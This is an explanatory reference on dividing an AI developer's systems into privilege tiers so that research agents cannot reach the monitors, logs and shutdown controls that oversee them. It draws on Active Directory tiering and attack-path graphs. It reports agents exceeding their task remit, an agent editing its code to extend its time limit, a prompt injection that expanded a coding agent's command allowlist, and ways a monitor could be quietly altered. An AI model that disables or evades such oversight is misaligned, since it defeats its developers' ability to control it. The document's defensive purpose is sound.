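# Privilege Tiering for AI Agents Inside AI Developers' Own Infrastructure

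## Research agents and the systems that oversee them

A research agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop. It reads a file or an error message, chooses an action, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use research agents to write code, launch experiments and repair the computing systems they use to train new models. The agents need access to those systems, and the monitors and controls people use to supervise the agents may run on the same machines or nearby ones. Privilege tiering, a method from corporate network security, is one way to separate the agents from the systems that oversee them. Administrators sort systems and accounts into tiers by how much power they carry, and prevent less trusted tiers from controlling more trusted ones.

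### What an agent touches when it repairs a training job

A researcher whose training job stops overnight might ask an agent to get it running again, and this kind of work is ordinary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's staff find agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which the company's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

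The failed job ran on a cluster, a large set of machines that many researchers share, where a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. It ran inside a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs and partly isolates it from other programs on the same machine. The agent reads the logs, finds that a library update broke the code that loads the training data, and changes the library's version number in the code repository. The build system, a set of servers that turn source code into runnable software, then makes a new container image, the file from which containers start. To read its data, the restarted job fetches a key from the secrets store, a guarded database that holds passwords and keys so that programmers don't have to paste them into code.

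At each of these steps, some system has to establish who is making the request. An account is an identity to which a system attaches permissions. Both people and programs have accounts, and those for programs are usually called service accounts. A credential is whatever proves the right to use an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Many credentials are tokens, strings of characters that a system issues to a person or program, often for a limited time. Systems commonly accept a token from whoever presents it, so an agent that finds an employee's token in a stray file can often act as that employee.

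| Step in the repair | System | Credential | What the same credential might also allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the job's logs, later restart it | Cluster scheduler | Cluster token | Stopping or changing other people's jobs |
| Change the library version | Code repository | Repository token | Editing code that other teams rely on |
| Make a new container image | Build system | Build account's key | Replacing images that other services run |
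| Give the job access to its data | Secrets store | Service account's token | Reading the passwords of unrelated services |
| Close the alert about the failure | Alerting system | Alerting key | Muting alerts about anything else |

The repair needs none of the powers in the last column. The agent may have them anyway if whoever set its permissions made them broad, which takes less effort than making them narrow. If the agent runs under the researcher's own account, it has all of the researcher's access, and the logs may record its actions under the researcher's name alone. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that responds to customers' security incidents, puts a catalogue of "non-human identities" first in a list of preparations for incidents in AI systems. The catalogue would cover service accounts, keys, and the chains of trust between services.

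### Three sources of danger

An agent with these credentials can do damage if an outsider hijacks it, if it makes a mistake, or if it pursues a goal that nobody set.

Attackers can hijack agents because agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, bug reports and open-source package documentation. Someone who plants instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection, may get the agent to follow them using the agent's credentials. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training might instead build in a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger activates later.

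An agent can do damage by mistake, without an attacker's involvement. The agent repairing the training job might delete the only saved copy of a half-trained model to free up disk space, or mute a whole class of alerts because one of them kept firing.

Agents can pursue goals that nobody set in very different ways. At one extreme is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals at odds with its developer's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns of a hypothetical case in which a developer might unknowingly put such a system to work on its own research, and the system could then gather resources from the inside, undetected. At the other extreme, an agent takes up a legitimate task but carries it out in ways that nobody sanctioned, which has already happened. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026),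 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents in a cyber test at the institute took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task. The institute had given them internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker has. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

In cases like these, it is hard to tell whether an agent that attacked a real target was mistaken about where the test ended or put success at the task above the limits on it. US government guidance classifies incidents by who gave the instruction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and which compromise the operator's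 controls. An agent that obeys an injected prompt or a backdoor counts as instructed, so the guidance does not treat the agent's behavior as the primary cause. This distinction helps investigators after an incident, but it is of little use to an engineer who sees an agent deleting log files and does not know why.

A permission limit works the same way whether a harmful request comes from an honest mistake, a hijacker or a scheming model. A secrets store, for example, refuses any request that the sending account has no right to make, whatever the reason behind it. Most other defenses are narrower. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does little to prevent honest mistakes, and better testing of an agent's competence does little to stop a hijacker. This breadth is the main attraction of permissions as a safeguard for research agents. People disagree about how likely scheming is,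 but even someone who thinks it far-fetched has good reason to want the same limits.

The cause does affect how hard an agent tries to get past its limits. A blundering agent finds a gap in its permissions only by accident, but a hijacker looks for one, and an agent determined to finish its task may too. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (SI stands for super intelligence, the guidance's term for the most capable systems). Limits also don't prevent harm within the access they allow, so an agent permitted to edit training code can ruin it for any of the three reasons.

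### How much work agents do

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than total human working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Many of those hours overlap because researchers run several agents at once.

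Use varies widely among researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Use is also growing fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate of the recent doubling time on a trend fitted to the company's spending figures. OpenAI's next update, which The Rundown AI summarized in November, put daily running time at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. The earlier figure of 3.1 was per human workday, so the two may not be directly comparable, and the rise is a rough guide at best.

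Running time is an imperfect measure of work, because an agent stuck in a loop for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a hard problem. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so the ratio does not mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three colleagues working unattended. OpenAI also notes that its figures miss some usage, and that "researcher" covers anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

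The workday count also omits access, which matters more for security. An agent that summarizes papers all day from a read-only account counts as one workday, and so does an agent that repairs the scheduler with administrator rights. OpenAI's breakdown of tasks gives some indication of the mix, though it doesn't show which credentials the agents held. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. That category has grown since, along with technical help and the monitoring of training runs, and these jobs tend to bring an agent close to shared systems. High-level planning remains a minimal part of agents' output.

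### Why monitoring alone is not enough

Agents are active for more than three hours for every hour of human work, so people cannot read everything they do. Developers therefore rely on oversight systems, the tools through which people supervise agents. A monitor, often a second AI model, reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Logs record agents' activity for later review, and alerts notify a person who can step in. Access controls determine which requests succeed, and shutdown mechanisms stop running agents.

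Monitoring agents for misuse is an imperfect substitute for limiting their permissions, partly because of timing. A monitor that reviews actions afterward can report a deleted archive or a copied password, but it cannot restore the archive or make the password secret again. To block actions beforehand, it must assess each one quickly, often from a fragment of a long task, and every false alarm delays somebody's work.

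Monitors also have to recognize what they see, and that is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. When a monitor misses something, the damage depends on what the agent could reach. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise states that the more access an agent has, the greater the potential harm if it acts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions.

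A monitor is itself software. It runs on a machine, under an account, from an image made by a build system, and it writes to storage that somebody administers. Anyone who controls any of these can stop it from detecting misuse. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. A monitor gives no protection if the agent can switch it off, so monitoring depends on permissions that prevent this. Permissions also depend on monitoring, because an agent needs some access to work and only a monitor can detect when it misuses that access.

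The question for an AI developer is then this: can an agent, through any chain of access, alter or disable what supervises it?

"Any chain" is the hardest part to satisfy. Suppose the agent that repaired the training job has no rights over the logging system, so a reviewer who looks up its permissions finds no problem. But the agent may start jobs on the cluster, and one of them lands on a machine where a maintenance program has left a token. The token opens the secrets store, which holds the administrator's password for the logging system. Nobody decided to give the agent power over the logs, but several people each granted something that seemed reasonable, and together those grants gave it that power. "Alter" matters as well, because an agent can escape a monitor without shutting it down. A filter that drops one account's entries from the log, or an alert threshold set slightly too high,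 would be enough and would be harder to notice.

The question is about what an agent could do, regardless of its inclinations. It has a definite answer for a given network at a given time, but that answer can change when somebody adds a permission.

### What kinds of evidence exist

An outsider would need a map of a real developer's accounts, machines and permissions to answer the question for that developer. The same map would be very useful to an attacker, so developers have good reason to keep it private. In 2025, Stix and colleagues described a significant information gap about how AI companies deploy their systems internally, and the evidence since then has been mostly indirect.

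Corporate security provides design rules and the reasoning behind them. These can establish what follows if administrators keep to the rules, but the rules were written with human intruders in mind. Post-mortems of compromised company networks show how real attackers got from a minor foothold to the systems that control everything else. The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 is much closer to the subject because it involved actual agents inside an AI developer, but it is a single case. Experiments on narrowing an agent's permissions allow proper comparisons, but their tasks and networks are simpler than a developer's own.

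Developers also describe their own practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company oversees agents that act on its systems. Only the developers have full access to the facts behind such accounts, and they choose which facts to publish. Outside review helps only to a limited extent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. A list of which agents can reach which systems would be at least as sensitive, since it could also help intruders.

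## How tiered administration works in company networks

Company administrators have dealt with chains of access for well over a decade, mostly on networks of Windows computers. These networks usually store their accounts in Active Directory, a Microsoft service that records users, their groups and their permissions. Computers and accounts under common administration make up a domain, and one or more domains make up a forest. Servers called domain controllers hold the records and check credentials. A domain administrator can create accounts, read or delete data, and install software on any machine in the domain.

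### How one sign-in can cost a company its network

Suppose an employee opens an infected attachment. The attacker now controls one workstation, but the employee's account has limited access to other systems. When the machine starts malfunctioning, an administrator signs in to fix it. Windows keeps a credential in memory so that the administrator doesn't have to retype a password for every shared folder. This credential is often a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the password. In an attack called pass-the-hash, the attacker copies the hash and uses it in place of the password to sign in to other machines.

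If the person who came to help was a domain administrator, the attacker now controls the whole domain. If the helper only looked after workstations, the attacker signs in to those and searches their memory for more credentials until finding a domain administrator's. Using access to one system to gain access to others is called lateral movement.

Microsoft's white paper *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014) observes that companies frequently used shared, long-lived passwords for everything from the least important print server to the domain controller. Newer versions of Windows helped by keeping fewer kinds of credentials in memory. But the paper warns that no single feature can solve the problem, because credential theft depends heavily on how administrators work. It advises companies to assume that an attacker already controls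 a machine on the network, and to limit where the attacker can go from there.

### Three tiers and a rule that runs both ways

The white paper sorts administrative power into three tiers. Tier 0, the highest, has direct or indirect control of the forest, its domains or its domain controllers. Tier 1 controls servers, and Tier 2 controls workstations and other devices. Each account, computer and application that matters for administration belongs to exactly one tier.

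An account may not control anything in a higher tier. This rules out obvious routes, such as an entry in a permission list, and less obvious ones, such as a management program that runs on a higher-tier machine but accepts commands from a lower-tier console.

An account that controls a higher tier may not sign in to a lower-tier computer, because that computer would then hold the account's credential. A domain administrator therefore may not sign in to a laptop, despite having the authority to repair it. Domain administrators can still manage lower tiers from a higher-tier tool that doesn't expose the credential. For example, they might edit a server administrator's account record from a console on a domain controller.

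A network needs both halves of the rule. Even if permissions are set correctly, an attacker can steal a domain administrator's credentials when the administrator signs in to an infected laptop. Careful sign-in habits don't prevent an attacker from using a compromised helpdesk account to reset that administrator's password, if the account has permission to do so. Jungles and colleagues adapted the model from two older security schemes, Biba and Bell-LaPadula. Biba stops less trusted users and programs from altering more trusted data. Bell-LaPadula stops secrets, which in a tiered network are credentials, from flowing down to people without clearance.

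### The clean source principle

One account or system controls another if whoever holds the first can change, command or impersonate the second. When someone signs in to a computer, that computer usually holds what it needs to act as them, so *What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023) counts the computer as controlling the user. The ban on using a more trusted account to sign in to a less trusted computer is therefore also a ban on letting something less trusted control something more trusted.

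The general rule behind tiering is the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* states that this principle requires all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the thing they secure. If an attacker controls A, and A controls B, the attacker controls B. A domain controller is therefore no safer than the laptop used to administer it, and the laptop is no safer than whatever installed its operating system.

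Knudsen and colleagues extend this to dependencies that would not be enough for an attacker on their own. For example, an account might require both a password and a physical security key, so a thief with only the password could not log in. The researchers would still protect the password to the same standard, because the thief may already have everything else the attack requires.

The principle follows almost directly from what control means, but it is hard to apply because there are so many dependencies to trace. Microsoft notes that most companies have many thousands of control relations, which build on one another and sometimes form loops. Microsoft does not apply the principle in full in its own advice. It accepts personal devices for ordinary work, where the data is worth less, but not for privileged work. It considers a rigorous review of the whole supply chain, including installation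 media, appropriate for organizations that face highly sophisticated attackers, but ranks that review below its other measures.

### Which step of the attack each measure blocks

Giving an administrator separate accounts limits what a thief can reach by stealing one. Loder (2017), a Microsoft field engineer, writes in *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin* that an Active Directory administrator may need four: one for email and browsing, and one for administering each tier. Loder concedes that this gets hard to do and would accept three if one is used only for Tier 0. If malware steals the account used to repair workstations, the thief can reach workstations but nothing in a higher tier. Jungles and colleagues also require a different password for each account, because otherwise a thief who learns one password can use every account.

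People in a hurry will use whichever account works, so the network has to block the wrong one. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* lists Windows settings that deny an account the right to sign in at the keyboard, through remote desktop, over the network, or as a background service or scheduled job. Administrators distribute these settings through Group Policy, the Windows system for configuring many computers at once. The restrictions keep a domain administrator's credential out of a workstation's memory, where the attacker in the example found it. For companies without these limits, Microsoft describes a first step, a minimal set of policies that isolates domain administrators and domain controllers.

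An administrator who types a password on an infected machine still gives it to the attacker, even if Windows refuses the sign-in. Jungles and colleagues therefore also recommend authentication policies, which limit an account to specific computers. An attacker who has stolen the password then can't use it from any other computer.

Administrators use dedicated computers for administrative work, which Microsoft calls privileged access workstations. They use these workstations for nothing else, because email and web browsing could infect them. The white paper recommends blocking all outbound internet access from the workstations, blocking any incoming connection that isn't explicitly needed, and running only approved software.

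Many companies would prefer a cheaper arrangement in which administrators keep their ordinary laptops and connect through a jump server, a guarded machine that stands between them and the systems they manage. This violates the clean source principle. As Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* explains, an attacker who controls the laptop can impersonate its user, which undermines the jump server as well. Jungles (2013), in *Pass the Hash and Other Credential Theft and Reuse*, had already rated jump servers as minimally effective against credential theft and requiring a lot of effort, and gave smart cards and multifactor authentication the same ratings. A second factor proves who is signing in, but Windows can still hold a reusable credential afterward. Microsoft now asks for multifactor authentication on every administrative account anyway, because it stops an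 outsider who has only a password.

Under what Microsoft calls just-in-time access, an administrator has no special rights until they activate a role for a fixed period, often with a colleague's approval. An intruder who steals the administrator's identity between activations therefore gets an account with few powers. In an example from Microsoft's implementation guidance, an administrator signs in with a dedicated admin identity from a hardened workstation, activates a role, opens a specific administrative interface and performs the action. An intruder who is already on the administrator's machine can wait for the next activation, so the protection from the time limit depends on the workstation being clean. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* describes products for managing privileged accounts as valuable but not sufficient by themselves.

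These measures do little to stop lateral movement within a single tier. If every workstation has the same local administrator password, an attacker who compromises one can compromise them all without crossing into Tier 1. Microsoft's LAPS tool gives each machine its own password.

### What ends up in Tier 0

Tier 0 includes domain controllers and the accounts that administer them. It also includes everything that controls those machines indirectly, which makes it considerably larger at most companies.

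Many domain controllers are virtual machines, which run inside a hypervisor, a program that lets one physical computer act as several. A hypervisor's administrator can copy or alter a domain controller from outside, so Jungles and colleagues treat that person as equivalent to a domain administrator. They say the same about the remote-management hardware built into many servers, which gives the equivalent of physical access. Loder adds the storage that holds the virtual machines and the people who run that storage.

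Backup systems belong in Tier 0 because a backup of a domain controller includes its credentials, and the software that makes the backup must be able to read files regardless of their permissions. Windows has a built-in group, Backup Operators, with this power. Knudsen and colleagues describe how a member could remotely extract a domain controller's own account credentials and then use them to request everyone else's. A company also needs its backups after an attack. *Sécurisation de l'Active Directory et d'Azure AD* (2021), a white paper by Microsoft and the French consultancy Wavestone, warns that ransomware spreading through the directory also encrypts the backup systems unless they are dedicated machines outside the production forest.

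A certificate authority issues digital certificates, which computers can accept as proof of identity. Anyone who controls one that the directory trusts may be able to issue a certificate in a domain administrator's name and sign in with it, without stealing anything from the administrator. *Secure admin enclaves*, a guide to isolating administrative work, groups certificate infrastructure with the other systems that can "reset or mint credentials".

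Management and security tools are easier to overlook because people think of them as protection. Antivirus software, log collectors and configuration tools often install a program on every machine, and many of these programs take instructions from a central console. Modern endpoint detection products, which watch computers for signs of attack, usually let an analyst run commands on any machine they cover. If such a product covers a domain controller, anyone who can operate its console can control the domain. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises companies not to install third-party antivirus, detection or backup software on domain controllers. This prevents people from using those tools to take over the domain, but it also reduces visibility into the machines that matter most. Where such tools do run on domain controllers, Loder counts their platforms, and the teams that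 run them, as Tier 0.

As the list grows in this way, Loder raises the possibility that some companies may have no Tier 1 or Tier 2 at all, because everything they own can control the directory. Such companies can shrink Tier 0 by removing powers that systems don't need. For example, a service account that only has to edit one department's user records can have rights over those records alone. Loder would like a company to have about five Tier 0 credentials, not a hundred, because each extra credential is one more that an attacker might already have. The limit doesn't mean that the company trusts the virtualization team less than the directory team.

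Experts still disagree about some borderline cases for Tier 0. Loder considers an identity management system that can edit ordinary users but not administrators, and leans toward leaving it outside Tier 0. An attacker who compromised it could do serious harm, but the administrators would keep control of the directory and could repair the damage. Knudsen and colleagues define Tier 0 as the assets that control enterprise identities, plus their security dependencies, so a system can belong to Tier 0 without controlling the directory itself. Loder's boundary protects a company's ability to recover, while theirs gives more weight to the users an attacker could impersonate in the meantime.

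### Finding the members that nobody listed

Loder's method amounts to listing the domain controllers and their administrators, then adding every account or system that has a control relation to something already on the list, and repeating this until a full pass adds nothing new. The final list contains everything from which an attack path, a chain of control relations, leads to the domain controllers. Building it by hand is impractical in a large company, but a standard graph search can do it, with each account or system as a point and each control relation as an arrow.

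Attackers thought this way before most defenders did. Jungles and colleagues describe an intruder who sees the network as a graph of dependencies, collects credentials to extend it, and looks for a path from the compromised computer to the target. In 2016, three researchers released BloodHound, a tool that draws this graph for Active Directory and finds the shortest path to a chosen target. Microsoft's tier model was already several years old, but according to Knudsen and colleagues, companies had no way to verify that they had implemented it. *What is Tier Zero* appeared on the website of SpecterOps, which has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells a commercial version of BloodHound that maps all the paths to Tier 0. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could check thousands of chained permissions without such a tool.

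People whose jobs seem unrelated to Tier 0 may still be able to reach it. For example, members of Print Operators, a built-in Windows group, can by default sign in to domain controllers and load device drivers there. A driver runs with deep access to the machine, so whoever manages the printers may also be able to take over the domain. Members of another built-in group, Account Operators, have full control of most user, group and computer records, and Windows protects only some of the sensitive ones from them. In most companies, that leaves them a path to Tier 0.

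Other arrows in the graph are temporary. BloodHound records one whenever a user has a session on a computer, because the computer then holds the user's credentials. If a domain administrator signs in to a server, that server's administrators gain a path to Tier 0 that a yearly review would probably miss.

The graph shows which paths are possible with known techniques, but someone still has to decide what to do about each one. Usually they either remove the relation that creates the path or treat the object it starts from as part of Tier 0 and protect it accordingly. Some groups have no known path. Knudsen and colleagues leave Group Policy Creator Owners out of Tier 0, although Microsoft's list includes it, because its members can edit only the policies they created and cannot apply them to anything. They include Cryptographic Operators, despite knowing of no attack, because that group has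 local privileges on domain controllers and someone might find a way to use them.

### From tiers to planes

The tier model was designed for companies that ran their own Windows servers in their own buildings. As companies moved to cloud services, many powerful accounts ended up outside Active Directory, where the old sign-in restrictions did not apply. Microsoft's replacement, the enterprise access model, uses planes instead of tiers. The control plane contains the systems that determine who can access what. The management plane contains the tools staff use to deploy, configure and run systems across the company. The data/workload plane contains the applications and data that matter to the company.

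| Old tier | What it covered | Its place in the enterprise access model |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control of the forest, domains and domain controllers | Control plane, which now includes cloud identity systems and some network controls |
| Tier 1 | Control of servers | Split between the management plane and the administration of individual workloads |
| Tier 2 | Control of workstations and devices | Access pathways for users and for applications |

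Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* says the new model "supersedes and replaces" the old one, but it keeps the central rule that nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one. Splitting Tier 1 separates business value from technical control. A payroll application may be very valuable to the business but have little control over other systems, while a deployment tool may hold no valuable data but be able to change every server.

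Quest's *Implementing a tiered administration model in Active Directory* argues that Microsoft's documentation is misleading because the new model does not replace tiering inside Active Directory. The dispute is small in practice, since Microsoft still recommends a tiered approach for companies that must keep running Active Directory on their own servers, and most large companies in 2021 ran Active Directory alongside a cloud directory.

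The current version of the model includes AI agents. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* lists them among the general access pathways, beside users and applications, and describes them as acting on a user's behalf or autonomously, with dedicated identities. It says companies should apply the same policies to agents as to everyone else. A dedicated identity avoids the problems of an agent that runs under its user's own account. Murphy (2026), in *As AI adoption scales, is your access strategy still viable?*, writes for Microsoft that each new AI tool or agent brings additional identities and permissions, and that existing access models are starting to show strain.

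An agent that administers systems would presumably be subject to the stricter rules for privileged access, since Microsoft includes non-human identities among privileged ones. Those rules fit people better because a person can read email on one computer and administer servers from another, while an agent often uses its credentials in the same session in which it reads a stranger's bug report.

### Why the separate administrative forest fell out of favor

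For about a decade, the strictest form of tiering kept administrators' accounts in a small, hardened forest, separate from the production forest that ordinary users were in. Microsoft called this design the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), but most people called it the red forest. Administrators could still sign in to the production forest with these accounts, and Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* describes how a company could restrict those sign-ins to specific machines. An attacker who took over the production forest would not find the administrators' accounts in it.

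By March 2021 Microsoft had stopped recommending a second forest as its standard advice, according to Bresman (2021), in *Microsoft's Red Forest Is End of Life, What Now?*. In *Enhanced Security Admin Environment*, Microsoft says a second forest is complex and expensive to run, and protects only the administrators of Active Directory on a company's own servers, not cloud administrators or other sensitive roles. Microsoft argues that cloud-based controls cover more people and take less time to deploy.

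These objections concern cost and coverage, and none suggests that isolation failed to protect the accounts inside. Microsoft tells companies with a working red forest that they don't need to retire it urgently, and accepts the design for isolated sites where cloud services may be unavailable. It also still runs a similar architecture itself, citing the extreme security requirements of providing cloud services worldwide. The retirement is therefore good evidence that most companies should not build a red forest, but weak evidence about whether an organization with unusually valuable systems and the staff to maintain one should.

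### How often companies achieve the separation

The case for tiering rests mostly on experts' reasoning about which systems control which others, and on the failures that consultants and incident responders have seen. The available figures measure how often separation is missing. None compares companies that have tiers with similar companies that don't, so the figures can't show how many break-ins tiering prevents.

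Few companies appear to keep their administrative tiers separate. In Wavestone's 2020 Active Directory audits, the auditors compromised the client's systems in under 24 hours 80% of the time, and fewer than 10% of clients had correctly implemented good security practices. This evidence is limited because a consultancy's clients aren't a random sample of companies, and "good practices" covers more than tiers.

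Similarly, 93% of Microsoft's ransomware response engagements revealed insufficient controls on privileged access and lateral movement, according to the company's summary of its annual *Digital Defense Report* for the year to June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Every company in that sample had called for help with an attack, so companies whose controls worked would mostly be absent. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common weak controls are among companies that escaped attack.

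The following year, Microsoft (2023) again found administrators with excessive permissions, who often exposed their credentials on workstations used for ordinary internet work. But it also rated the "return on mitigation" for each gap, to help companies decide where to invest. Fixing a lack of privilege separation and providing hardened devices for powerful accounts both got the lowest of three ratings. Fixing an insecure Active Directory configuration and improving protection for local accounts each got the highest rating against most of the attack techniques they affect. A fix with a large benefit can still have a low return if it takes a lot of work, but a company with a limited budget could reasonably start elsewhere.

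Companies now have more trouble implementing tiering than recognizing the need for it. In a 2021 survey that Microsoft and Wavestone cite, 53% of large companies had a project under way to secure Active Directory. Yet Wavestone's auditors often found that paths to Tier 0 remained after administrators had changed their habits, hidden in dangerous permissions on Tier 0 objects or kept open by misuse of powerful accounts. They also regularly found abandoned domains that the rest of the network still trusted. Some organizations had hundreds of domain or enterprise administrators, although good practice is fewer than five. Microsoft and Wavestone attribute this partly to pride, since losing administrator rights can feel like a demotion, and partly to convenience, since teams ask for service accounts with excessive rights to make new applications easier to install.

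## Dividing an AI developer's systems into tiers

Microsoft's tiers start from the domain controllers, since whoever controls those machines controls every account. An AI developer also has to protect its monitors, logs and shutdown controls, and work out which tier its agents belong in relative to these systems. This is harder than assigning an employee's laptop to a tier, because an agent doesn't run on just one machine.

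### Three servers behind one agent

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, divides an agent's work among three servers in *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. Redwood expects even careless developers to end up with a similar design. The inference server holds the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and generates text on request. The scaffold server runs the agent's loop: it stores the agent's memory, sends it to the inference server, reads the reply, and carries out the action specified in the reply. The execution server runs the agent's code and returns the results. The three servers are probably separate physical machines, because inference needs specialized chips that many services share, and one scaffold service can direct many execution machines.

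The agent has a different amount of power on each server. On the execution server it can run any command, so a cautious designer assumes that it controls everything inside its sandbox (the isolated environment where its code runs) and, if the isolation fails, the rest of the machine. On the scaffold server it supplies only text, in the form of requests that the scaffold interprets and notes that build up in the agent's memory. It also supplies only text to the inference server. In normal operation, the agent can change the programs on the scaffold and inference servers only by submitting edits to the code repository for the developer to merge and deploy.

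Redwood argues that the common phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on" hides important differences. An agent working on a customer's laptop is no better placed to steal its own weights than an outside hacker, because the weights are in the developer's data center. A research agent is much closer to them, since it may query the inference server as part of an experiment. Some research also requires a copy of a model's weights on the execution server itself. Redwood prefers queries when they are enough, because the developer can attach any monitoring it likes to the inference server. An agent with both weights and chips could write its own loop to run more agents without monitoring.

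The scaffold is a natural place for safety checks because the agent's requests pass through it before they are carried out. It can use a weaker but more trusted model to judge whether a command looks safe, then run the command, flag it for a person, or replace it with another. The check offers little protection if the agent can access the scaffold. The company Sakana AI ran its research agent's code directly on the machine that ran the scaffold. The agent edited its code to extend its time limit, and on other occasions it started too many processes and used so much disk space that the computer crashed.

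A check can also fail if the agent can change a small part of it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp kept a list of commands it could run without asking in a settings file that it could edit, so a planted prompt could get it to add malicious commands to the list. The researchers propose preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person's approval for any edit.

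### A tier map

The map below is this reference's own synthesis of Redwood's three servers and the control plane of corporate networks. It doesn't describe any particular developer's systems. Tier 0 holds the oversight systems and whatever controls them, Tier 1 holds the infrastructure that researchers share, and Tier 2 holds the places where agents run code.

| System | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
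| Identity service | 0 | It can create an account with any permission |
| Secrets store for oversight systems | 0 | Its keys let the holder act as an administrator of the monitors |
| Monitors, and the scaffold servers that call them | 0 | Whoever controls the scaffold can skip the check |
| Log storage and alerting | 0 | Whoever can edit records or mute alerts can hide an action |
| Shutdown controls | 0 | They have to work after other safeguards fail |
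| Inference servers | 0 for the monitor's model, 1 for others | Swapping the monitor's model changes its verdicts |
| Model weights | 1, except the monitor's | They are valuable, but control nothing until a server runs them |
| Schedulers | 1, if people can stop jobs without them | They control every research job |
| Training clusters | 1 | Many researchers' jobs depend on them |
| Package stores | 1, with a separate store for Tier 0 | They supply software to every machine that installs from them |
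| Agent sandboxes | 2 | They run code that nobody has checked |

Model weights go in Tier 1, even though they are among the most valuable things a developer owns, because tiers depend on control rather than value, as with the payroll application in Microsoft's model. Someone who steals a copy of the weights does great harm but still can't use them to switch off a monitor. Tiers don't replace the separate protection that weights need against copying, such as limits on how much data a machine can upload. Redwood also points out that inference servers don't need to open connections to the outside, although an attacker who could change their code might pass the weights to the scaffold server and send them out from there.

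The scheduler's tier depends on how the developer stops jobs. According to its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI is developing company-wide tools that halt evaluation jobs by type of job, type of agent or task. If such a tool relies on the scheduler to kill jobs, anyone who controls the scheduler can stop the tool from working, so the scheduler belongs in Tier 0. It can stay in Tier 1 if the developer has another way to stop jobs, such as cutting a machine's power or network connection from outside. Canceling the agent's credentials is a poor substitute because it doesn't cancel requests the agent has already submitted (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*), so queued jobs could still run.

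Training clusters are hard to assign to a tier because they also run agents' code. Redwood suspects that agents doing work that needs many chips will submit jobs to a shared queue instead of having their own execution machines. A cluster machine running an agent's job is then effectively a sandbox, and should hold only credentials that a sandbox may hold. Agents that repair the cluster need still more access, and some will need administrator rights over parts of Tier 1. That is acceptable as long as nothing in Tier 1 controls Tier 0. A mistake by such an agent might ruin a month of training, but people could still notice it and stop the agent.

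### Testing the map

Writing "Tier 1" beside a system does not stop it from controlling Tier 0. To find out whether it does, a developer can draw the kind of graph that BloodHound draws for Active Directory, with every account, machine, service and credential as a point and every control relation as an arrow. Write *u* ⇝ *v* if a chain of arrows leads from point *u* to point *v*, and count every point as reaching itself. If *V* is the set of all points and *O* is the set of oversight systems, then

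Tier 0 = { *v* in *V* : *v* ⇝ *o* for some *o* in *O* }.

Access controls are oversight systems, so this set includes everything in the corporate definition of Tier 0, plus the monitors, logs and shutdown controls, and any systems that control them.

Let *A* be the set of points that agents hold from the start, such as their accounts and sandboxes. The test is that no point in *A* has a path into Tier 0. Any point with such a path also has a path to an oversight system, so it is in Tier 0 by definition. The developer therefore only has to check that *A* and Tier 0 have no point in common. The same kind of search that finds Tier 0 in Active Directory can do this, starting from the oversight systems. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points and arrows, so even a very large network is manageable.

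Bouillot and Gras proposed analyzing Windows networks through such chains, which they called "control paths", and ANSSI tells organizations to find their "trusted core" in much the same way. For an AI developer, the search needs a different starting set, because one that begins only at the identity service would miss an account that can only delete logs.

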